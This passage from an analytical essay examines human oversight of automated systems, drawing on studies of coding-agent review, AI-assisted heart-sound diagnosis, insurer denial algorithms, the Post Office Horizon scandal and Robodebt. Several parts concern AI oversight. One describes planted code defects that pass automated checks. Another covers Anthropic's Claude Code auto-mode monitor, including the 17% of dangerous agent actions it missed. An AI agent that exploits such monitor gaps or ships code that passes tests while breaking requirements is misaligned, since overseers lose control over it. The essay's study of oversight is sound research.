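As a further shortcut, the developers assumed that code is correct if it passes its tests. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people oversee a coding agent when that assumption is false. They gave 36 participants six short programming tasks each. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks and code with an obvious defect, which made an automatic check fail, in another two. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, a planted error that broke one of the written requirements but still passed the check. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code.

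They missed the silent defect in 43 of the 71 tasks with a usable result. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was barely higher when they had found and fixed the defect.

Participants went beyond the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 tasks, but in 23 tasks they only did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 tasks they examined a risk that the requirements raised, and in 35 of these they produced evidence of the defect. In five of those 35, they didn't realise what the evidence meant. They recognised the defect in the other 30 and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects by other routes.

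In one billing task, the program had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor sensibly testing cancelled charges would necessarily reveal the error. A participant had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund to see whether the balance came to zero. Being active was not enough for this, because she also had to understand the task well enough to guess how the code might go wrong.

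Participants with more programming knowledge fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The less skilled participants were not correspondingly less confident, so an organisation would learn little by asking its reviewers whether they felt able to check the code. Time spent was more informative, as participants took an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it.

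After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results from the first three tasks, the share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They checked no more often, but they were better at targeting their checks and interpreting the evidence. Practice may explain some of this improvement, but the result still suggests that reviewers improve when they learn what they missed, which benefits reviewers almost never find out.

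A visible failure may have a similar but shorter effect. Participants fixed half of the silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The lower figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues rightly treat it as suggestive.

These were short laboratory exercises, and one participant admitted to trying less hard because little depended on them. The defects also varied in difficulty, with participants fixing 75% in the billing task and 8% in another. The overall failure rate therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, and is a poor guide to how often working programmers miss errors. The finding about confidence is more likely to apply to real work, since code that passes its tests gives working programmers the same false reassurance.

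### Physicians and a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether trained professionals do better when they can examine the evidence themselves. In their randomised experiment, 48 physicians each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system's recommendation. They could replay each recording as often as they liked and see two visual displays of the sound, but the AI gave no reasons for its recommendations.

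The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations by hand to make them less reliable with each block of ten recordings.

| Block | Recommendations that were correct | Physicians' accuracy after seeing them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81% |
| 2 | 60% | above 60% |
| 3 | 50% | above 50% |
| 4 | 0% | 58% |

In the first block, the physicians would have done better by accepting every AI recommendation. In the other three, they did better than the AI, so they must have rejected some of its mistakes, but they did worse than physicians working without it. Schlicker and colleagues could make this last comparison because half of the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the recommendation. The accuracy of these first answers did not change significantly over the experiment.

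The last block is the easiest to interpret because every recommendation was wrong and there were only two possible answers. A physician was right only when she went against the AI, so an accuracy of 58% means that physicians followed the wrong recommendation 42% of the time. In this block, the researchers had also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as another sign that something was broken.

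Most of the 48 physicians did not report that the AI had become less reliable, even after ten consecutive wrong recommendations. Six reported it on their own initiative after the experiment, and the number rose to 18 when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed.

Part of the explanation is that physicians were never told the right answer during the procedure, as the paper describes it. Their only clue was that they kept disagreeing with the AI, which could also mean that they were wrong themselves. Many seem to have drawn that conclusion. Those who answered first lost confidence in their own unaided judgements, although these were as accurate as before, and they did so before they lost trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to question themselves rather than the system.

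The experiment has some limits. Eighteen of the "physicians" were final-year medical students, although experience made no difference to the results. Participants had one narrow task, with no patient to examine and little other clinical information. The AI also got worse much faster than most real systems would, and always in the same order. That should have made the decline easier to notice, whereas tiredness and competing demands on a ward would make it harder. Because the mismatched displays appeared only in the last block, we cannot separate their effect there from that of the wrong recommendations.

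### When explanations help

When a reviewer can't see the grounds of a decision, the usual proposal is to make the system explain it. An explanation can give her something to check, but it can also persuade her merely by making the recommendation sound well founded. She may find it hard to tell which is happening.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five experiments, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. Suppose the fraud system flags a claimant for receiving three large deposits in March that match no declared income, and highlights them on the bank statement. The reviewer can check this by looking at three lines. Suppose instead that the explanation is that the claimant's spending resembles that of known fraudsters. To check that, the reviewer would have to investigate the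 whole case, which the system was supposed to save her from doing. With eighty cases a day, she will probably accept the explanation without checking it.

The same review cites work in which people relied less on an AI's wrong answers when it gave partial solutions than when it gave no explanation, and least when it gave complete solutions. It also mentions a design that split a data analysis into goals and assumptions that users could edit, which made them better at verifying the result. All of these gave people something they could follow and test themselves.

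Without that, explanations can do harm. *AI Watchdog* reports that they sometimes make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people take fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Dovetail's *Avoiding the moral crumple zone*, an article on a company website, describes an experiment in which hundreds of clinicians used a deliberately biased AI to diagnose the cause of patients' acute breathing problems. Their accuracy fell by eleven points even though the AI gave explanations. This account is second-hand, but it fits the experiments on effort, since checking a claim about a patient's lungs is about as hard as making the diagnosis.

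For a single case, an explanation only has to point the reviewer to good evidence, even if it misstates why the system flagged the case. The fraud software might flag a claimant because of her postcode and then generate an explanation about her deposits. If the deposits do prove fraud, the reviewer is right to stop the payment. But the reviewer would never learn that the software was selecting people by postcode, and would go on receiving files from the same few streets. Anyone deciding whether to keep using the system needs to know its real grounds.

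An explanation is likely to help a reviewer if it points to evidence outside the system, if she knows enough to assess that evidence, and if assessing it is quicker than starting from scratch. These conditions are hard to meet for the systems that most need explaining, because people often use AI for tasks where checking the answer would be slow or impossible.

### Deciding before seeing the output

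In Buçinca and colleagues' designs, people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. This is one kind of cognitive forcing, a family of designs that interrupt quick acceptance of a system's output. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for the same purpose.

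Early results were encouraging. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance more than explanations did. Forcing should also work in theory, because a person who has already formed a view can compare the recommendation with it and can't simply adopt the recommendation as her starting point.

Answering before seeing the recommendation did not help physicians in the heart-sound experiment. Schlicker and colleagues randomly assigned half of them to answer first, and expected this group to reject more of the mistaken recommendations. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. In the last block, the physicians who answered first were right 52% of the time, which is close to chance, and the others 65%. Each group had only 24 people, and their scores varied widely, so this is weak evidence that answering first makes physicians less accurate.

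*AI Watchdog* cites another study, of 373 people who judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of the AI's recommendations. The designs failed particularly with people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who presumably needed them most.

The favourable results may still be correct for the tasks that produced them. Forcing makes a person form a view, which may be enough when she can judge confidently but would otherwise not have bothered. It cannot make her keep that view. The physicians formed their own judgements, then abandoned them too often when a supposedly excellent system disagreed.

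Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time on her own, believes that the AI is right 96% of the time, and assumes that their mistakes are independent. The chance that she is wrong and the AI is right is 0.20 × 0.96, or about 19%. The chance that she is right and the AI is wrong is 0.80 × 0.04, or about 3%. So when they disagree, she should think the AI is right about six times out of seven. Changing her answer to match the AI's is a sensible response to any single disagreement, and making her write down her own answer first doesn't change that.

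The number of disagreements should have alarmed her. On these assumptions, she and the AI should disagree on about two recordings in ten. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, she would disagree with it whenever her first answer was right, or about eight times in ten. To notice this, she had to keep count across cases while concentrating on each one, and nothing on the screen helped her. For physicians who answered first, the software stored both the first answer and the recommendation, so it could have counted the disagreements and displayed a warning.

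Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than a physician under time pressure to detect a malfunction of this kind, because they can monitor large numbers of cases. They also suggest that forcing may help physicians keep their diagnostic skill by having them continue to make their own diagnoses, though the experiment did not measure this. Forcing also makes every diagnosis take longer.

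## Refusal: how defaults, penalties and lack of time make "no" unusable

The physicians in the heart-sound experiment could reject a recommendation by choosing the other answer, which took no longer than agreeing and required no justification. At work, disagreeing with a system usually takes more time or carries more risk than agreeing with it, so a reviewer may understand a case well and still be unable in practice to say no.

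An organisation can get rid of refusals without forbidding them, by keeping the right to refuse in its rules but making it too slow, risky or futile to use.

### The price of one refusal

In the benefits office, stopping a payment takes one click. Suppose that refusing to stop it opens a form, and the reviewer needs ten minutes to write her reasons and attach evidence. The form is sensible in one respect, since an auditor may want to know why the agency kept paying someone its own software had flagged. But approvals can also be mistaken, and only refusals require the extra work, so she will be tempted to approve in a borderline case.

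Targets can make this worse. Suppose the agency expects reviewers to agree with the system 98% of the time, and 4% of the system's recommendations are wrong. A reviewer who caught every mistake and made none of her own would agree 96% of the time and miss the target.

Her supervisor may also reverse her refusals. She then faces the consequences of refusing, and the claimant still loses the money. After a few reversals, she will probably learn which refusals are upheld and stop attempting the others.

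She must check 25 cases on average to find one mistake, which takes five hours if a proper check takes 12 minutes. The form takes another ten minutes. If her supervisor reverses half of her refusals, each mistake she corrects takes more than ten hours of work. She could approve the same cases unread in a minute or two, so even a diligent and confident person might give in.

### Ninety seconds per case

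Even if she faced no penalty for refusing, she would need time to find out which recommendations to refuse. With eighty cases a day and twenty minutes per check, she had to skip most of the checks. Suppose the agency buys better software that cuts a proper check to 12 minutes, and raises her target to 320 cases a day. She would then have 90 seconds per case in an eight-hour day, and checking every case would take 64 hours.

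If she spends the whole day on proper checks and approves everything else unread, she can check 40 of the day's 320 cases, or 12.5%. At a 4% error rate, about 12.8 of the 320 recommendations are wrong, and a random selection of 40 cases will include about 1.6 of those on average. About 11 honest claimants therefore lose their payments each day through decisions filed under her name.

These invented figures assume that she takes no breaks and recognises every mistake in the cases she checks, so they probably overstate how many she would catch. She could do better by choosing which cases to check, but even if some clue led her to 40 cases with an error rate of 16%, she would catch only 6.4 mistakes, half of the total. Or she could spend 90 seconds on every case and catch the obvious mistakes, but she would miss those that only the bank statements reveal.

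Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, put computer scientists and psychologists in a similar position. Workshop participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the kinds of answer the AI tended to mark too generously, or concentrating on borderline grades. Some concentrated on answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade, though this is not an obvious way to find mistakes.

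The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people can in principle understand the machines they build, but understanding them may take much longer than the machines take to act. People act so slowly, he wrote, that "our effective control of our machines may be nullified", as when a driver hits a wall before he can react to what he sees. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt should first be sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

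The benefits software does wait for the reviewer's click, so she could stop it. But it produces recommendations eight times faster than she can check them, and she can't leave them waiting and still meet the agency's target.

### Doctors who signed denials in batches

In many US states, a company doctor must review a health insurance claim before the insurer can reject it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica, working with the Capitol Forum, reported that the insurer Cigna handled some of these reviews with a system called PxDx. Software checked each claim against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for that test or treatment. If the patient's diagnosis wasn't on the list, the claim went to a company doctor for denial. Former employees said that the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said that a batch of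 fifty took ten seconds.

According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 of them. At one minute each, those would have taken her about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

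PxDx changed Cigna's default. The company used to pay many small claims without reviewing them because that was cheaper than a traditional denial, which could cost a few hundred dollars in staff time. This expense had protected patients, but once a denial cost almost nothing, Cigna could start rejecting claims it used to pay. When it considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it estimated that this would lead to over 17,800 more rejected claims a year and save about $2.4 million. A doctor who thought one of these patients deserved payment would presumably have had to take the claim out of the batch and open the file, with no obvious reward.

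Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said PxDx was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also denied that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.2 seconds or with the account of Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list. Muney said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. He defended the system by saying that it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny, and that individual review would be an administrative hassle. He may be right about most of the claims, as the reporting doesn't establish how many denials were wrong. But a list of diagnoses can't account for information found only in the patient's file, and finding such information is the main reason to involve a doctor.

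Patients sued Cigna over automated claim denials. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that a federal judge in California let part of the case proceed but dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for denied benefits, with permission to amend them. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed in August, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and both sides were still questioning witnesses. They proposed that the plaintiffs ask the court in late October to let the case continue as a class action.

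### A target of one per cent

At naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, the pressure on staff was more explicit. The company managed nursing-home care for insurers of older Americans. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compared each patient with a database of six million others to predict how long the patient would stay. A case manager gathered the medical records, ran the algorithm and could recommend a longer stay. A company physician then made the final decision.

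Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained internal documents showing that case managers had to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the predicted days in 2022, and within 1% in 2023. The target applied to a manager's patients as a group, so under the 1% target, ten patients with a predicted total of 100 days could stay a total of 101. To give one patient an extra week, a manager would need patients with about 700 predicted days in total, such as about 41 patients predicted to stay 17 days each, unless other patients left early. One case manager had 27 patients, and had reached 40 during one recent week.

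Former case managers said that most of their requests for longer stays failed. In 2021, staff complained that one physician kept overturning their recommendations. A supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". Managers asked employees who repeatedly departed from the algorithm whether they needed retraining. One case manager said the company fired her for missing her goals, including the length-of-stay target, although she had also missed paperwork deadlines.

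UnitedHealth denied that naviHealth gave employees incentives to use the tool to deny care. It said that medical directors make these decisions under Medicare's coverage criteria, while naviHealth said the 1% target was one of several measures and did not apply to individual patients. An average allows a manager some exceptions, but only a few before she needs other patients to leave early. By the summer of 2023, the case managers covered in one internal presentation had risen above the target. The accounts of staff pressure come from a handful of former employees, some of them anonymous, but the documents confirm the targets.

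Two families sued UnitedHealth in 2023, and their case depends partly on whether these human roles were real. UnitedHealth's insurance documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims, so the court let the plaintiffs argue that using the algorithm broke the contract. *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), from the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, requires UnitedHealth to produce records about how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made recommendations, and documents about whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions.

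The order does not decide whether the algorithm determined coverage, but it cites a Senate investigation finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase fits the former employees' account, but it would also fit a successful effort to cut unnecessary stays, which had been a real problem in Medicare. *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that the parties were still arguing in August 2026 about whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence.

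### Clerks in Poland and police in Spain

Public officials also rarely overrule such systems, even when nobody profits from their agreement. In 2014 Poland's employment offices began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. A clerk asked the person a series of questions, typed in the answers and received a profile, which the clerk could change. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reports that clerks changed 0.58% of profiles. The explanations included lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective.

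The figure may understate the clerks' influence, because a clerk who wanted a different result could have altered the answers before the computer processed them. That would be a hidden form of refusal, like the Dutch officials' covert discretion. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018, holding that the rules for profiling belonged in a statute, not a ministerial regulation. The government abolished the scheme the following year.

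In Spain, police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. An officer fills in a questionnaire about the case, and the software assigns a risk level that guides how much protection the woman receives. Officers may raise the level but not lower it. In a 2022 external audit, Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, found that officers kept the software's level in 95% of cases.

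The one-way rule makes sense, because an underestimate can be fatal. But an officer who raises the level commits colleagues to extra patrols on personal judgement, while one who leaves it alone can point to the software's assessment if something goes wrong. In 2024 the *New York Times* reported, in *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her*, on a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, 55 of them at negligible or low risk. This shows that many of the low ratings mattered, though it doesn't prove that the officers could have known better, and these 98 were a tiny fraction of all the women assessed. Spain introduced an updated version, VioGén 2, in 2025.

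As with the police in Durham, a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that these officials had stopped thinking. Presenting people with a known mistake and counting how many refuse it gives stronger evidence.

### Approving an AI agent's commands

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has done this with its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent originally asked permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and that repeated clicking led to approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

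Most commands are harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. A more telling comparison is with Claude Code's plans for whole tasks, which users reject 39% of the time. Part of the difference must be because plans need changing more often and rejecting one is a normal part of deciding what to do. Still, these users clearly don't approve everything, and they seem to refuse when a decision comes up rarely and concerns something they have an opinion about.

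Anthropic then hired 1,053 testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. At some point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after fifty or more requests.

The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so real users may be more careful. But the stakes were equally low at the start of a session, which makes it harder to attribute the decline to low stakes. We would expect such a decline if the requests themselves wear people out.

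Many users had already found ways to avoid the requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission request, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which another AI model handles most approvals. This model examines the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, because those might lead it to allow something dangerous. It blocks actions that appear destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans.

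Auto mode blocked 937 of the experiment's 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. Requiring both to approve every command would therefore have stopped 943 (89.6%), so human review would have added almost nothing while still requiring people to click through every command.

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. Its earlier test, which had less favourable results, used 52 dangerous actions that Claude Code had attempted in real sessions, and auto mode missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode may be worse than manual approval for someone who carefully reads every request, and recommends human review for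 high-stakes changes.

Auto mode looks like an improvement for everyone else. It stops attributing to users thousands of decisions they weren't really making, although it doesn't restore their ability to refuse bad commands.

### Screeners who did refuse

People don't always give in. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since 2016 a program has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a fault made the program display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later worked out the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions.

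The screeners' decisions changed after the county introduced the program, so they were paying attention to it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even among the highest scores, where declining to investigate required a supervisor's approval. So people can still refuse when a procedure makes refusing harder, at least when they have good grounds.

The screeners had such grounds because they had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's history in the county's records. They didn't need to know about the fault to see that a score made no sense. A Cigna doctor with a batch of fifty unopened files had neither source of information. The study of the screeners was observational, so it can't establish how much each source helped.

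### Do overrides make decisions worse?

Perhaps organisations are right to discourage refusals. If people usually override a system when it is right, making refusal harder will improve decisions, whatever its effect on the reviewer's agency.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found something similar among American judges who use an algorithm's recommendation when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have done, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The survey of human-AI combinations by Vaccaro and colleagues supports a similar conclusion. However, the combinations did outperform people working without AI, so the survey gives no reason to go back to unaided judgement.

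When a system is usually right, a reviewer who catches most of its mistakes can still make more mistakes than she corrects. If 4% of the benefits recommendations are wrong, there are 24 right ones for every wrong one. Suppose the reviewer refuses 60% of the wrong recommendations and only 5% of the right ones. Over 320 cases, she makes about 8 good refusals and 15 bad ones. To correct more mistakes than she makes, she must be more than 24 times as likely to refuse a wrong recommendation as a right one.

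But this treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If stopping an honest claimant's payments does ten times as much harm as paying a dishonest one a little longer, she only needs to be 2.4 times as likely to refuse a wrong recommendation as a correct one. On that view, the reviewer with 15 bad refusals is doing well. An agency that wants to discourage overrides should first decide how bad each kind of mistake is, which it can't do by counting correct decisions.

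The study of judges also contains the best reply to the objection. The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness when they overrode it. Some evidence suggests that they made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked, and reacted less to dramatic but uninformative events. Similarly, if the benefits reviewer has found out that the suspicious deposit was a loan from a sister, she has information the software lacks. But she probably shouldn't act on a mere feeling about the claimant.

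Getting that information takes time. With 90 seconds per case, she sees little that the software hasn't already taken into account, so her refusals will be close to guesses and the objection will hold in her case. An agency could then cite her poor overrides as a reason to discourage refusals further, even though it caused them by giving her too little time. The heart-sound experiment suggests another reason to keep refusal usable, because only disagreement helped once the AI had failed.

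### Making refusal usable

The cheapest remedy is to change what happens to cases that nobody has checked. The benefits agency could let a fraud flag lapse after two weeks unless a reviewer has looked at the file, so that the claimant's payments continue. It would pay some fraudulent claims as a result, which would give it a reason to hire more reviewers or send them fewer flags. At present, honest claimants lose payments because the agency has too few reviewers. The default should favour the less harmful mistake, so in VioGén an unread warning should instead lead to more protection.

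The agency should also make refusing about as easy as agreeing. It could remove agreement from its targets. When a supervisor reverses a refusal, it could require a written reason that responds to the reviewer's. At naviHealth, this rule would have forced the physician to explain why a patient who still needed intravenous antibiotics could leave. Requiring a written reason for every approval would be less useful, since a reviewer with 320 cases would soon paste the same sentence into each one.

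Asking for fewer approvals probably helps more than making each one harder to give. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add friction at strategic points, but they note that people don't easily switch from quick to careful thinking in the middle of a task. People are therefore likely to click through one serious request among fifty trivial ones just as they do the rest. It is better to remove the trivial requests, as auto mode does, and present the serious ones separately. Anthropic's figures for plans suggest that people will engage with serious requests presented this way.

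In the benefits office, this would mean sending the reviewer the 40 cases a day in which her judgement is most likely to matter. The agency would still have to decide what to do with the other 280. It could stop flagging them, or let the software act on them alone and admit that it does. It should also have someone check a random sample of them, because otherwise nobody would notice if most of the mistakes were among them.

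Reviewers also need protected time, and managers can calculate how much. Checking 320 cases a day at 12 minutes each takes eight full-time reviewers. If the agency can only pay for one, it can review 40 cases a day, whatever its target. Software that disables the approve button for a few minutes won't give reviewers more time unless the target falls too, since they will open several files at once. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating overseers and training them to recognise fatigue. The decline over Anthropic's test sessions makes it plausible that rotation would help, but the experiment didn't test whether a break restores attention.

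Legislators can require some of this. *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, an article by Knight produced by the vendor CureIS Healthcare, describes an Arizona law that took effect in July 2026. Under the law, a medical director must review a claim individually and exercise independent judgement before a health insurer denies it as medically unnecessary. No doctor could do that in 1.2 seconds, so an insurer that complied would have to employ more doctors or deny fewer claims.

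## Revision: when a decision can no longer be corrected

Reviewers will miss some mistakes, however easy their organisation makes refusal. The person harmed by a mistake is the most likely to notice it, and she has to get the decision changed from outside. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that research on human oversight mostly overlooks her. Researchers ask whether a judge, doctor or caseworker still exercises sound judgement when using AI. Ji wants them to ask whether the person subject to that judgement "retains room to understand, question, and reshape" it.

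Ji's paper is a philosophical argument, more about big life choices, such as a career, than about benefit claims. But the complaint seems fair. The experiments with heart sounds, defective code and dangerous commands all measured how many mistakes the reviewer caught, and none included a patient or customer who could object afterwards.

### Decisions, records and rules

Suppose the benefits agency stops a claimant's payments because her file lists the loan from her sister as undeclared income. Both the decision and the entry in her file are wrong. The rule that produced the entry may also be wrong, if it makes the software count every large unexplained deposit as income.

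An appeal usually concerns only the decision. If the claimant wins, her payments resume, but the software may stop them again at the next check if the entry stays in her file. Even if a clerk also corrects the entry, the same problem can recur the next time her sister lends her money, and it can still affect other claimants who borrow from relatives.

An agency can have a fair appeals office and still repeat the same mistake indefinitely. Suppose a rule wrongly stops 10,000 people's payments each year, 2% of them appeal, and they all win. The agency reverses 200 decisions and could truthfully report that every valid appeal succeeded. The other 9,800 wrong decisions stay in place, and the rule produces another 10,000 the next year.

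Changing the rule doesn't undo decisions already made under it. Somebody has to review them, and by then the people affected may have lost things the agency can't return.

### Branch accounts at the Post Office

Around September 1999, Britain's Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches, most of which were run under contract by self-employed postmasters. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry led by a retired judge, reports that some employees of the supplier, Fujitsu, knew before the launch that Horizon could show losses that had never happened.

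A postmaster discovered a shortfall when she compared the cash and stock in her branch with Horizon's figures. If Horizon showed £1,000 more than she had, she could count again or phone a helpdesk, but she could see only part of the data behind the figure. Jacqueline McDonald, who ran a branch in Oxfordshire, made 256 calls about transactions and balancing before the Post Office suspended her in 2008, and says she got no meaningful help. Many postmasters also complained that the helpdesk made them feel they were the only ones with the problem. A postmaster who believed that would look for her own mistake and be unlikely to suspect the software.

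A postmaster had to declare that the branch's accounts balanced before it could start a new trading period. Mr Justice Fraser described this step in the first of two High Court judgments in 2019. If Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, showed a shortfall, the postmaster could pay it at once or, if it was large enough, move it to a central account, where the Post Office treated it as a debt. Horizon had no option for disputing it, so a postmaster who thought the figure was wrong had to accept it or stop trading.

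The standard contract made postmasters liable for losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error, but in practice the Post Office treated almost any Horizon shortfall as such a loss. Computer Weekly's *Post Office boosted its coffers as Horizon system threw up unexplained shortfalls* quotes a witness named Peberdy, who says that the Post Office had "nothing to lose" from unexplained losses because postmasters had to cover them.

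Paying also hid the error. If the missing £1,000 had never existed, a postmaster who paid it from her own money made the Post Office £1,000 richer. Her accounts then balanced and appeared to show a real loss that she had repaid, so anyone who checked them later would find nothing wrong.

Many people were involved in McDonald's case, but none of them corrected the mistake. Her line manager came to the branch to query its cash, and auditors followed. The Post Office then asked her for more than £93,000, which she didn't have, and prosecuted her. She first denied every charge, then admitted false accounting. Her barrister advised her to admit theft as well to reduce her sentence, and she did. In January 2011 a judge sentenced her to 18 months in prison. The inquiry's account mentions nobody in this sequence who checked whether the money had ever been missing. The Court of Appeal quashed her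 conviction in April 2021.

These case histories come from the postmasters' evidence, which the Post Office did not challenge at the inquiry, and Williams makes no findings about the details. But he finds that the Post Office maintained "the fiction that its data was always accurate", although some of its employees knew or should have known otherwise.

Postmasters could occasionally get a decision reversed. Between 50 and 60 of the people prosecuted over Horizon shortfalls were not convicted, but the Post Office kept prosecuting others in England and Wales until 2013. The High Court established in its second 2019 judgment that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely, but postmasters had no comparable way to correct their own accounts.

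About 555 postmasters had to sue together to change the rule that Horizon was always right. They won in 2019, twenty years after its launch. In 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions at once by statute, so people did not have to appeal one by one. The inquiry heard its evidence in public but has not yet published its detailed account of who knew what. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (July 2026), the chair writes that he is still some months from finishing the other five volumes.

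### Robodebt and the missing payslips

In Australia the claimants had a tribunal that was independent, listened to them and often ruled in their favour. The error continued anyway.

The Department of Human Services started the scheme known as Robodebt in 2015 to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid since the 2010–11 financial year. A person's benefit depended on her earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office supplied only totals for longer periods, often a whole year. The department's computer spread each total evenly over the fortnights, a method called income averaging.

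Suppose a casual worker is on one employer's books all year. She earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims nothing. Then the shifts stop, and for the other 13 fortnights she correctly reports no income and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight. Her annual income is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. Someone earning that much every fortnight would be entitled to only $50, so the computer calculates that the department overpaid her by $450 a fortnight, or $5,850 in total, although she owes nothing.

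Income averaging is accurate for people who earn the same wage every fortnight, but they seldom need benefits for part of the year. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, concluded that the method, as the department used it, was inaccurate and unlawful.

The worker then received a letter about the discrepancy. Before the scheme, an official would normally have investigated further, and could have asked the employer for payroll records. Now she had to find payslips that might be five years old, from an employer that might have closed. If she could not find them, or did not reply, the department used the average. The burden of proof had shifted from the department to her, and she had to show that she had not earned the money in those fortnights. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) quotes the commission as saying that people "were traumatised on the off-chance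 they might owe money".

She could ask the department for an internal review, but the reviewers worked for the organisation that had adopted averaging, and they did not necessarily know what the tribunal thought of it. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the senior official who ran these reviews admitted never reading an important 2017 ruling against the debts.

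After that, a recipient could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Shorten dates the first tribunal decisions questioning the legal basis of averaging to 2016. He was a minister attacking the governments that had run the scheme, but the commission also reported many such decisions. A recipient who won could escape her debt. However, according to the commission, the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and continued averaging other people's incomes.

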